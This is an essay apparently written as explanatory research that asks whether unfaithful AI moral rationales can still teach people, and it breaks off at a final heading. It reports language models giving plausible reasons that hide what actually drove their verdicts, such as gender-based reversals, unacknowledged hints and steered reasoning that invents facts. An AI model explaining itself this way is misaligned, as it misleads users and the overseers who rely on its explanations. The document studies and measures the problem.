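# Whether unfaithful AI moral rationales can still validly teach

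## Verdicts, stated reasons and what it means to teach

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions as well as factual ones. When a user describes a situation and asks what to do, the model usually gives a verdict (its judgment on the case, such as that an act is wrong) and a rationale (its stated reasons for that verdict). Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the university's news service, the UAB Reporter (2026), that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, even to that of the New York Times's Ethicist column.

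A rationale is a piece of text, though, and it may not match the verdict process, which is the computation inside the model that produced the verdict. When the two don't match, it is not obvious whether a person can learn anything about right and wrong by studying the rationale, or what such learning would prove about the AI.

### The laptop and the uncle

Suppose someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, and the next day another buyer offers $300. The seller asks an AI what to do, and it says to keep the agreement because a better offer does not cancel a promise. That is decent advice. But suppose the word "uncle" triggered the verdict and the promise had nothing to do with it. The AI recommends taking the $300 if "uncle" is changed to "stranger", and it still recommends selling to the uncle if the agreement is removed.

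Researchers look for triggers this way, by editing the prompt and running it again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated pipeline for doing so. In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short computer function returns in 26 of 30 runs when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". In another, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline, while "I love being accepted" left it a comedy. Such experiments show which part of the input changes the output, but not the computation in between. In the laptop case, too, "triggered" means only that part of the input changed the output.

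A kinship word could plausibly change a model's answers to some questions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) covers six models and 1,296 prompts about witnessing a crime, in which the wrongdoer ranged from a stranger to a family member. The closer the relationship, the less often the models predicted that people would report the crime. But their answers to "Is it right to report it?" hardly changed, with a median reporting rate above 0.9 for every model. The laptop case is therefore a stipulation, not a finding about how current models treat uncles.

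### Faithful and plausible

The usual source for these two terms is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg found researchers conflating the two ideas and insisted on separating them, though they did not coin the words and trace this use of "faithful" back to 1985. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if people find it convincing. The promise rationale is plausible and unfaithful, a combination that Jacovi and Goldberg thought might be the worst in some settings. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The judge has less reason to doubt the explanation if it is convincing.

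A system may give a convincing reason in place of the operative one because it learned from people which reasons are acceptable to give. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a second paper by the same pair, contains an invented case very close to the uncle. A system highlights the words that supposedly matter in a film review and then classifies the review from the highlights. The review calls the film an interesting one about the history of Iran, but disappointing in its length. The word "Iran" tips the system towards "negative"; if the word were "Hawaii", the result would be "positive". But the system learned its highlighting from human examples, and people avoid giving a reason like "Iran" out loud, so it highlights "disappointed". Promises are likewise the sort of reason people like to hear. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models, whatever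 their size, overwhelmingly used the moral language of the highest stages of human moral development, and that in some of them the stated justification did not match the chosen action.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic can always find an input for which the two diverge. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or over a given range of inputs. If the AI's verdicts depended mostly on agreements and slightly on kinship, the promise rationale would be largely faithful.

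Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a score. Their principle is that anyone who has read a faithful explanation ought to get better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. They compare an observer's accuracy with and without the explanation and divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

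A score of 1 means the explanation makes prediction perfect, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative score means it misleads. Their material includes a real example similar to the laptop case. GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

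People also often use "post-hoc" as if it meant "unfaithful". A post-hoc rationale is one that the model writes after its verdict is settled. Readers can't tell this from the order of the words on the screen. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) points out that a model that generates text piece by piece may still fix its conclusion early and build the justification to fit. A post-hoc rationale can still be accurate. If the AI settled on its verdict on reading "uncle" and then wrote "because he is your uncle", the rationale would be both post-hoc and faithful.

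Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found both mismatches in multiple-choice questions that were not about morality. They planted a hint in the prompt, such as a line reporting a Stanford professor's answer, and tracked the model's confidence in its final answer after each step of its written reasoning. In some models, the reasoning never mentioned the hint but still shifted confidence towards the hinted answer. In others, the reasoning cited the hint as the reason for the answer while confidence stayed flat, so it described the cause correctly but did not contribute to the answer.

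### Sound, whoever states it

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Everyday moral reasons rarely come in deductive form, so we can use a slightly looser standard and call a rationale sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion.

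The argument behind the laptop advice is that the seller agreed to sell to the uncle, and an agreement binds unless the other party waives it or something weightier overrides it. The uncle has not waived it, and an extra $100 is not weighty enough to override it, so the seller should keep the agreement.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that agreements bind. Liberman (2020) observes in *Consequentialism and Promises* that philosophers and ordinary people widely assume a general obligation to keep promises, and that this obligation seems to hold in many cases where breaking the promise would bring better results overall. This is an old difficulty for consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their outcomes, and a determined consequentialist could reject the premise as it stands. Anyone who accepts it has a sound argument for keeping the agreement, and that soundness doesn't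 depend on anything about the AI that gave the argument.

Kinship may matter morally too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers often class promises as "special" obligations, alongside obligations to family and friends. So "because he is your uncle" may be a serious reason, but it is a different one, and it leads to different answers when the buyer is a stranger.

People also give good justifications that are not their actual reasons. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, describe a manager who rejects a technical upgrade for lack of budget, when the real worry is what the change would do to the manager's own role. Lack of budget remains a good justification, but they note that an insincere justification cannot reliably guide action, since the manager would still refuse if the money were found. The laptop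 rationale is an unreliable guide to the AI's behavior in the same way, because the AI would still recommend selling to the uncle even if he were happy for the seller to sell elsewhere. The rationale may still be a good guide to what the seller should do.

### Four answers that can come apart

Faithfulness, soundness, plausibility and the ability to teach are separate properties, and a rationale can have any one of them without the other three. In every row below, the verdict is to keep the agreement, and the word "uncle" still triggers that verdict.

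| Stated reason | Faithful | Sound | Plausible | Teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word 'uncle' appears in your message." | yes | no | no | no |
| "The promisee's claim-right persists until waived or outweighed, and neither has happened." | no | yes | no | no |
| "$200 is plenty for an old laptop, and wanting more is greed." | no | no | yes | no |
| "Going back on an agreed price brings seven years of bad luck." | no | no | no | yes |

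The claim-right version is a correct argument, but an ordinary seller may not follow or trust it, and so may learn nothing from it. The greed version is easy to accept but misleads the reader later, when they tell someone who has made no promise that accepting the higher offer is wrong. A reader can laugh at the bad-luck version and still notice that it points to the agreed price. If the reader used to overlook agreements and now checks for them because of that silly sentence, their judgment on new cases improves. The last two columns depend on who is reading; a moral philosopher might find the claim-right version convincing.

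The AI's original rationale, about the promise, is unfaithful, sound and plausible. Whether it teaches is something only learners can show.

### What "validly teach" can mean

The teaching effect of a rationale is how much it improves a learner's unaided judgment on new cases, when the learner can no longer ask the AI. Measuring this effect requires a comparison with people who saw only the verdict, since a bare verdict such as "keep the agreement" may already teach something.

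A learner who has absorbed the point about promises would disagree with the AI in three new cases. In the first, the seller had agreed on $200 with a stranger. In the second, the uncle had asked about the laptop but nobody had agreed on anything. In the third, the uncle had agreed to buy and then told the seller to take the better offer. The learner would say that accepting the $300 is wrong only in the first case, while the AI, going by "uncle", would say it is wrong only in the second and third.

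Suppose, with invented numbers, that learners who see only the verdict get one case in three right, and learners who also read the rationale get all three right. The teaching effect is two thirds. An observer then uses the same rationale to predict the AI's own answers. If guessing would get one in three right and the observer gets none, the normalized simulatability gain is (0 − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3), or −1/2. The learners have learned a good deal about promises from a rationale that misled the observer about the AI.

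People who ask whether an AI's rationale can "validly" teach may be asking about that learner's improvement. The word has a looser meaning here than in logic, and it can also refer to at least two other claims.

Someone may want the learner's new beliefs to be justified, or may want the learner to have moral understanding, which means grasping why an act is right or wrong well enough to explain it and to judge similar cases. The reader of the bad-luck version has improved without this understanding, because they have a habit that works but don't know why it works. Deference, which means adopting a verdict because of who or what gave it rather than because of the reasons offered, can also increase the number of correct answers without improving understanding. A learner's understanding can also improve with no change in score, as when a person who always kept agreements out of habit comes to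 see the point of keeping them.

The claim may instead be that the AI must be good at moral reasoning because people learned to judge better from its reasons. Here the relevant distinction is between moral performance, which is producing acceptable moral outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them right. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) credits a similar distinction to a 2026 paper by Haas and colleagues, who also worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence more broadly, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles.

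Jacovi and Goldberg had already rejected a related inference, from a user's success to the faithfulness of an explanation. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with the highlights because the nicer-looking ones accompany correct answers, yet the highlights reveal nothing about how the system decides. Those users were judging whether to accept a given answer, which is easier to improve than judgment on new cases without the system. The laptop case has the same gap between success and faithfulness, since a learner could get all three new cases right, and understand why, after reading advice from an AI that would get all three wrong. Failure to teach is equally poor evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. An AI that decided by the promise, and accurately explained this but only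 in the language of claim-rights, might leave its readers judging just as they did before.

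## How models' stated moral reasons depart from what produced the verdict

In the laptop case, a single word determines the verdict, but the rationale never mentions it. A rationale can be unfaithful in at least three other ways, and an experiment that detects one kind of unfaithfulness can easily miss the others.

### Four kinds of unfaithfulness

A rationale may leave out a factor that affected the verdict, which we can call omission. Suppose the AI tells the seller to keep an agreement only if the buyer is family, but its rationale mentions only the agreement. The rationale is true but incomplete. Someone using it to predict the AI's verdicts would correctly expect the AI to let the seller take the $300 when the buyer is an uncle with no agreement, but would wrongly expect it to tell the seller to keep an agreement with a stranger.

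A rationale may also name every factor that mattered but misdescribe how those factors led to the verdict. "A better offer does not cancel a promise" suggests that no offer could justify breaking one. But perhaps the AI weighed the promise against the extra $100 and would have recommended breaking it for an extra $2,000. Raising the price in the prompt would expose this, but removing the promise would not, because the verdict does depend on the promise. A learner would pick up a stricter rule than the one the AI follows.

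Hidden bias occurs when a rationale conceals a factor that should not have decided the matter. The original laptop story, in which the word "uncle" alone determines the verdict, is an example. But kinship may be a respectable reason, so a clearer example would be an AI that tells sellers to keep their agreements with aunts but not with uncles, and cites the promise whenever it tells them to keep one. Hidden bias is strictly a form of omission, but it deserves its own name because training a model to give acceptable reasons rewards it for leaving such factors out.

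Finally, a rationale may have no connection with the process that produced the verdict. The AI reads a case about a sale and an agreement, along with its own verdict, "keep the agreement", and writes the reason that usually accompanies the two. It would have written the same reason if a coin toss had produced the verdict. Such a rationale could be accurate by luck, but nobody could rely on it.

Most experiments look for these failures by editing the prompt and, as *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes, observing how both the verdict and the rationale change. Observing only the verdict shows what influences it, but not whether the rationale mentions that influence. Even observing both may not distinguish a rationale that hides a bias from one that has no connection to the verdict, since in either case the cited reason may have no effect. To tell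 them apart, researchers have to intervene on the model's internal state or its written reasoning.

### Reasons given before the decision and after it

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons models gave when told to reason step by step before deciding with those they gave when told to decide first and then explain. It used 640 short trolley-style vignettes in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. The groups had one to five members and varied in gender, age, social status and fitness.

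To classify the reasons, the researchers read about 100 responses and drew up a list of 16 rationales. Eight are consequentialist, appealing to outcomes such as the number of lives saved or a person's future contribution to society. The other eight are deontological, appealing to duties, rights or fairness, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled the responses. Its labels matched the researchers' own fairly well on a sample (F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

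The "reasons gap" below is the consequentialist share of the rationales minus the deontological share, so it runs from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist). The utility score covers cases with groups of unequal size and runs from 0 (the model always saves the smaller group) to 1 (it always saves the larger).

| | All dilemmas | Age | Gender | Social status | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
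| Reasons gap, reasons first | 0.052 | 0.364 | −0.143 | −0.042 | 0.028 |
| Reasons gap, decision first | 0.230 | 0.576 | −0.003 | 0.103 | 0.243 |
| Utility, reasons first | 0.792 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.769 | 0.795 |
| Utility, decision first | 0.641 | 0.610 | 0.672 | 0.632 | 0.648 |

Reasons given after the decision were more consequentialist than those given before it in every category, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Consequentialist rationales made up 52.6% of the reasons given beforehand and 61.5% of those given afterwards. Samway and colleagues say that reasoning before the decision favors deontological principles. This is true relative to reasoning afterwards, but the reasons given beforehand were still slightly consequentialist on average. They were deontological on average only in the dilemmas about gender and social status.

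Models that decided first talked more about outcomes but saved the larger group less often. These two results can be consistent, because "future contribution" is a consequentialist reason for saving one doctor instead of five criminals. The researchers hypothesize that a model forced to decide at once falls back on associations with demographic traits that it learned in training, then constructs a consequentialist justification, which would make this a case of hidden bias.

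Their main evidence that the later explanations are less faithful is a set of correlations across models. For each rationale, they tested whether models that used it more also had higher or lower utility scores. The correlations were generally much stronger for reasons given before the verdict than for reasons given after it. If a model's explanations reflect what determines its verdicts, models that cite the number of lives more often should save more lives. When the correlation is weak, the explanations are less informative about what the models do, as one would expect of text written mainly to satisfy a request for reasons.

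There are more innocent explanations, though. When the reasoning comes first, the model uses it in deciding, so it can influence the choice and create a correlation without being a complete account of the decision. The models also made different choices in the two conditions, so the two sets of reasons do not explain the same decisions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain a prediction may influence the prediction, and here the utility score rose by 0.151 when the reasons came first. The utility score measures only one aspect of a choice, so a model that spared people for their fitness, and said so, would be faithful but could still show a weak correlation with utility. A correlation across models also cannot show that any particular explanation was false, and Samway and colleagues say that they cannot establish causality.

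The study also compared six "reasoning models", which developers train to deliberate at length before answering, with their closest conventional counterparts. In five of the six pairs, the reasoning model gave more consequentialist reasons even though both models reasoned before deciding, so order alone does not explain which reasons a model gives. Training on human preferences, by contrast, made the stated reasons more deontological in three of four models, while their choices saved the larger group more often. The labels again make this result hard to interpret, because an appeal to the equal worth of every life counts as deontological but also favors saving more people.

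When a model is asked to answer first, its later reasoning may rationalize that answer. *OMIT the Action* (2026) examines models' preference for doing nothing in hard moral decisions. Two of its prompting methods could strengthen that preference even though they involved reasoning, and the paper suggests this is because the model reasons after it has already given an answer that favors inaction. It contrasts these methods with a prompt that makes the model state a moral principle before answering.

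### Choices that a probe can read before the reasoning starts

To find out whether a model's choice was settled before its reasoning began, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the eventual choice from the model's internal activations at a given moment. If the probe succeeds before the model has written any reasoning, information predictive of the choice was already present in the activations.

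Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The task was tool use and had nothing to do with ethics. Given a user's request and a list of software functions, the model either called one or didn't. Before the model wrote its first word of reasoning, the probe scored above 0.90 on both models and both test sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random case in which the model calls a tool above a random case in which it doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

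They then tried to change the choice. They subtracted the average activations in cases without a tool call from the average in cases with one, which gives a direction **v**, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations **h**:

**h′** = **h** + α**v**

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. When the model was reasoning, the strongest settings flipped between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, test set and direction. A direction of similar size taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

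In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available function sets the volume. Without the push, the model reasons that it cannot play songs and says so. With the push, it reasons that the user wants the song and that the function is for volume, "so the correct action is to set the volume to 100".

Two AI judges sorted the altered reasoning into types. On one test set, they agreed on the type in 58 cases where Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool. In 53 of these, the model invented facts, default values or user wishes, and in the other five it noticed an obstacle and dismissed it. When the same model was pushed away from tool calls, the judges agreed on the type in 27 flips, of which 18 featured long hedging and only seven a smooth argument for the new choice. So the finding that reasoning "rationalizes" a flipped choice holds mainly for choices to act. In many other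 cases, the push did not change the model's choice.

Esakkiraja and colleagues kept applying the push while the model wrote its reasoning, so a flip does not show that the model's state before reasoning fixed the decision and the reasoning was only added afterwards. Qwen3-4B was easier to flip when it reasoned than when it didn't (62% against 29% for forced tool calls on one test set), which suggests that the reasoning helped the push change the model's choice.

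*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) similarly reports that a probe could decode answers in advance and that steering could change them. After steering, the reasoning sometimes used false premises to support the new answer, sometimes failed to support it, and often did both. The paper argues that the probe detects task-relevant concepts that are enough to determine the answer, rather than a separately stored answer. In the laptop case, if the early signal were the AI's representation of the agreement, the AI would have settled its verdict before writing anything, and its rationale about the promise would be both post-hoc and faithful.

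Models do not always commit to a decision early. In *Why2Speak* (2026), where a model decides whether to intervene in a situation, the signal for the decision was absent at first and appeared late. Probes could identify the kind of situation early, with a balanced accuracy of 0.506 among five options before the reasoning began, but this fell to 0.335 by the end.

There is less internal evidence on moral questions. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, recorded the most active neurons on 54 moral prompts and used AI-written descriptions to identify those related to ethics. These made up about 5% of the recorded neurons. The highest-ranked ethics neuron had a median rank of 3 in trolley problems, compared with 9 in the other prompts. But an active neuron need not affect the verdict, and the researchers leave that question to studies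 that intervene on the model. They cite one by Yu and others in which steering models along directions related to morality changed their outputs. That is evidence that moral concepts inside a model can affect what it outputs, but it doesn't show whether a rationale reports those concepts correctly.

### High-minded reasons and ordinary choices

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* uses models' written responses to examine whether they act on the reasons they give. It presented 13 models with six dilemmas, including one about a broken promise, and collected more than 600 responses. AI judges placed each response on Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development, which runs from fear of punishment to universal principles. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of responses, compared with about 20% for human adults. Roughly half of adults reason at stage 4, which emphasizes rules and social order.

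Some models combined arguments from stages 5 and 6 with actions that the study considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* calls this "moral decoupling". The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. Across all the models, though, justification and action were fairly closely associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect match).

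The mismatch is difficult to interpret. Kohlberg's stages describe how people argue for a choice, and people at the same stage can argue for opposite choices. Someone may keep a promise to protect their reputation or out of respect for persons, so it is unclear what would make an action by itself a "stage 3" action. Scoring actions by stage may therefore show mismatches between words and deeds that aren't there, although a real mismatch would be a sign of unfaithfulness. The study also acknowledges that the top of Kohlberg's scale closely resembles what developers reward models for saying, and that behavior alone cannot show what the training did inside the models.

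### Self-explanations as a guide to behavior

A prediction test by Mayne and colleagues contrasts with these results. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions from seven datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and trolley-style dilemmas, and explained its answers. Five other language models served as observers, which saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a closely related one, across 7,000 pairs of questions. In six of the datasets, the paired questions came from real records that differed in at most two features.

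Every model's explanations helped observers on average. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or a normalized simulatability gain of about 35%. Across the 18 models, the normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. These gains would be unlikely if the rationales were unrelated to the models' behavior.

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations helped slightly more. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with those from another family. So explanations from a model with no access to the original model's workings provided almost nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of what the observers learned apparently came from reasons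 that any capable model would give for that answer, and a smaller part came from something only the original model could report.

The positive case is much weaker on the moral dilemmas. The average gain was 6.0%, the lowest of the seven datasets, compared with 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. The gain was negative for all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models, with Gemma 3 12B at −30.4%. The advantage of a model's own explanation over an outsider's was also the smallest of any dataset, at 0.9 percentage points.

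The researchers caution against drawing firm conclusions from differences between datasets, which vary in difficulty and in many other ways. Inconsistency also limits the score, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. The researchers estimated this limit for two of the models, but most of the shortfall remained unexplained. Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

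A good average can hide such cases, as well as factors that rarely change the answer but matter a great deal when they do.

### Factors that change moral verdicts

Gender seems to be one such factor. The trolley-style case from GPT-5.2 described earlier is the clearest example, because it includes a rationale. The model had cited a principle of not taking active measures, but both of its choices killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal might be chance.

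Repeated trials make chance a less likely explanation. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), normally 50 times per version. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for abusing a woman and 6.10 for abusing a man. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.48 and 7.00 on the same two questions, but always answered 7 for torture, whether the victim was a woman or a man. Across all versions, Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7.

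Bolzoni and Capraro asked models only for a number, so their results show a biased verdict without any rationale that could hide the bias. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) reports that models may explain the same misconduct quite differently when only the gender of the person responsible changes. Each explanation could look reasonable by itself, so a reader would need to see both to notice anything wrong.

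Models' moral verdicts also change for reasons unrelated to the people in the story. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) varied features of the prompt that add no moral evidence, such as where the instructions appeared. Across four versions of the prompt, about 83% of "no one at fault" verdicts flipped. Visible deliberation did little to prevent this. Verdicts agreed less across versions when the models went back to check their reasoning than when they didn't, although ambiguous dilemmas probably encourage both the checking and the disagreement. A rationale that discusses only the people involved omits these influences, as would almost any human rationale.

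Studies outside ethics offer more direct evidence that rationales can omit what influenced an answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in 498 multiple-choice knowledge questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the answer. Twelve open models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. If moral advice works the same way, the final answer, which is what users normally read, is more likely than the private reasoning to omit what influenced the verdict.

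Studies of other tasks also offer evidence that rationales can be unconnected to the verdict. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) collected 3,578 justifications from models that had changed their answers for the worse. In an analysis the study treats as exploratory, a judge model classed most of them as post-hoc rationalizations that gave reasons about the content. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) examined models that judge other models' answers and found that they largely rewrote their explanations when the labels on those answers changed, even if the verdict stayed the same. That could mean that models produce the explanation and the verdict separately, or that they can word one reason in many ways.

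### Newer models and tests of cause

Newer models have succeeded the ones Mayne and colleagues tested, and developers' own reports do not replace those results. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), published in November, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some evaluations but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not include them systematically in its safety framework reports. Older tests with planted hints may not help much either. Mayne and colleagues point out that these tests become less useful as models get better at ignoring the hints, because a model that wasn't influenced by a hint has no influence to disclose.

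Tests of what causes a moral verdict are harder to find. *MoReBench* (2025) grades models' moral reasoning on 1,000 scenarios against criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. It measures how good the reasoning is, not whether the reasoning produced the verdict. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions to the same 30 dilemmas, the two sets scored almost equally, at 0.53 and 0.55. A model that reached its verdict because of the word "uncle" could still earn a high score by arguing well for it. A causal test would have to change the written reasons and see whether the verdict changed too.

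### Which kinds appear in moral verdicts

Hidden bias has the best support of the four. In the GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reversals, the verdict changed with gender, although the principle in GPT-5.2's rationale ignored gender. Bolzoni and Capraro's repeated trials show that gender can have a large and stable effect on later models' verdicts. How often rationales conceal such bias is unknown, because most of these studies did not collect both verdicts and reasons while changing one factor at a time.

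Models probably often leave out legitimate factors too. A 6% gain in predictability is compatible with many unmentioned considerations, but the score cannot identify them or show whether the model left considerations out or used the stated ones differently than it described. The second possibility fits Samway and colleagues' results as well as hidden bias does, but none of these experiments isolates it.

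There is no good evidence yet that models give rationales unconnected to the process that produced their moral verdicts. The small Gemma models' negative scores and the fairly close match between justification and action in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* are both compatible with such a disconnect, since a model that wrote its rationale to suit a finished verdict would also produce a match. But the models Samway and colleagues tested chose differently when they reasoned first, which suggests that reasons written before a moral verdict can influence it.

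## How a reason made up afterwards can carry information

An AI that invents a rationale after reaching its verdict can still base it on the case and the verdict. If its verdicts are usually right, a reason that would justify them has a fair chance of being a good one, even though it did not produce them. Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, has made a similar argument about people.

### Useful fictions

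In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) describes rationalization as a process that starts after a person has acted. The person makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and then often adopts them. This can add a false belief to a mistake. Suppose someone wants cookies and believes the cookies are in the kitchen, but wanders into the living room. If they decide that they never wanted cookies, instead of turning round, they now have a false belief and still don't have the cookies.

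Cushman answers that behavior also comes from instincts, habits and social norms, not only from sound reasoning or plain error. Natural selection, experience and cultural evolution have shaped these so that they mostly produce useful behavior. Behavior can therefore carry information that people don't consciously have. For example, an infant who crawls to a high edge pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that it pulled back because it believed heights are dangerous, it is wrong about its reason but has gained a true belief. Cushman calls such an explanation a "useful fiction".

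A belief is more useful than a reflex because it can be applied to new situations. In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women from eating certain kinds of seafood. Most of these are toxic and especially risky for fetuses and infants, but the women mostly follow the taboo because it is the custom. A mother who explains her own behavior by supposing the fish are dangerous can work out that she should not give them to her baby or to a sick relative either. She will be wrong about a few of them, since the taboo also covers some harmless species closely related to the toxic ones.

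Many bad explanations would fit the same behavior. Someone who recoils from a snake could conclude that snakes shoot crossbows. Cushman suggests that people roughly follow Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how plausible it was beforehand:

P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

Here *a* is the action, *d* the desires and *b* the beliefs. The probability of some desires and beliefs, given the action, is proportional to how likely they were to lead to that action multiplied by how probable they were to begin with. "Snakes shoot crossbows" would explain the recoil as well as "snakes bite", but it was far less probable to begin with. Background knowledge also helps people to ignore a mistaken reaction, so someone who jumps away from a rubber snake need not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous.

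Someone other than the person who acted can learn from the made-up reason. In response to two of the replies published alongside his article, Cushman added a route by which one person acts, makes up reasons and reports them to a listener, who adopts them. He notes that a reason can be more useful to the listener than an instruction, because people's circumstances differ. "Eat these cookies!" is bad advice for someone with a peanut allergy, but it would help that person to hear that the speaker eats the cookies for the peanuts. Similarly, a seller who knows that the laptop advice rests on a promise can tell that the advice no longer applies if the uncle withdraws.

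There is little direct evidence that people benefit from rationalizing. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, looked up the effect sizes in the experiments Cushman cites. In one, researchers tricked participants into thinking they had unconsciously chosen one vacation destination over another. The participants' liking for a destination then shifted by about 0.07 on a six-point scale. Cushman replied that the researchers had assigned these "choices" at random, so participants had nothing to learn from them. That is a fair defense, but it also means such experiments cannot show that rationalization is beneficial. Studies of a well-known word problem with a tempting wrong answer support Cushman better. People who get it right often cannot say why at first, but find a sound explanation after a moment's thought.

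### More predictable, less accurate

Cushman's critics offered other accounts of what rationalization is for. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, agree that it is useful but think its main benefit is making people easier to predict and so more attractive to cooperate with. Rationalization can do this even while making people's beliefs less accurate.

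To illustrate one problem, they describe a dog walker who takes the road instead of the river path, partly on instinct, and explains the choice by deciding that the river is frightening. The next day, the walker has both the original instinct and the new fear. The fear alone doesn't account for the whole aversion, so the walker explains the rest by becoming more afraid. If this continues, the walker ends up terrified of the river without having learned anything new about it.

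Their other objection comes from experiments. In one of their own, people judged that a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were identical. In another team's study, when an argument changed people's moral view of the death penalty, they also changed their minds about whether it deters crime. In both cases people adjusted a factual belief to suit a moral one. An AI could do something similar. After deciding that the seller should keep the agreement, it might add that the uncle will be deeply hurt if the seller backs out, which would leave the seller with an unfounded belief about the uncle.

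Giving a reason can also constrain what a person does next. Summers (2016), in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, gives the example of buying a book and saying that the purpose was to write notes in it. Whatever really caused the purchase, the buyer has endorsed this as a good reason for buying books in general, and can act on it consistently. Most people could not do the same with "because it's purple." Over time, the stated reason may become the real one. A person who gives up meat because a friend did, but cites the ethics of eating animals, may come to find the ethical argument convincing and act on it.

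Altay and Mercier (2020), in *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, attribute this consistency to social pressure. People who give a reason commit themselves to it and lose credibility if they later ignore it. Altay and Mercier think people choose reasons mainly for how acceptable they will sound, which is a poor way to find true ones. But because of the commitment, even a reason chosen this way is informative about what the speaker will do.

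### From instincts to trained models

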